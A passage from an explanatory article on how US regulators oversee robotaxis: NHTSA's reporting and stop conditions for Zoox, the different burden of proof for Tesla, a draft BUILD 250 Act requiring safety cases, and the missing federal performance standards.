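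In return, Zoox must send NHTSA monthly reports on events such as disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations. After an incident, it must provide crash data, video and police reports by set deadlines. It must also disclose major software and hardware releases, keep trained remote assistants available at all times, and stay off the road in bad weather. Zoox must be able to order every vehicle to stop operating if a safety risk is imminent. NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the permission.

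This is close to the limited permit in the example above. NHTSA can let the cars operate before it is certain they are safe because it will see how they perform and can stop them. But these rules require companies to inform NHTSA, and the public may not see the reports, as Tesla's redactions showed.

Zoox had to make its case to NHTSA because of how its vehicle is built, not because anyone thought its software was less proven than Tesla's. A Model Y has a steering wheel and pedals, so Tesla could certify it in the usual way and use it as a robotaxi without a federal exemption. If NHTSA thinks those robotaxis are dangerous, it has to investigate and show that they have a defect. The burden of proof therefore starts with Zoox in one case and with NHTSA in the other, regardless of how open either company has been.

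A draft bill in the House of Representatives, the BUILD 250 Act, would put the burden on manufacturers of self-driving commercial vehicles, such as trucks. According to Baker Donelson's description of the May 2026 draft, a manufacturer would need a documented safety case that its vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. The case would have to cover how the company tested the system, how it monitors vehicles in use, and how the vehicles detect and respond to people such as pedestrians.

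Someone also has to decide what counts as proof. The United States has no performance standards for self-driving systems, and NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to help write the first ones. Until they exist, a company told to prove that its cars are safe can reasonably ask which crashes count and which drivers its cars must be safer than.
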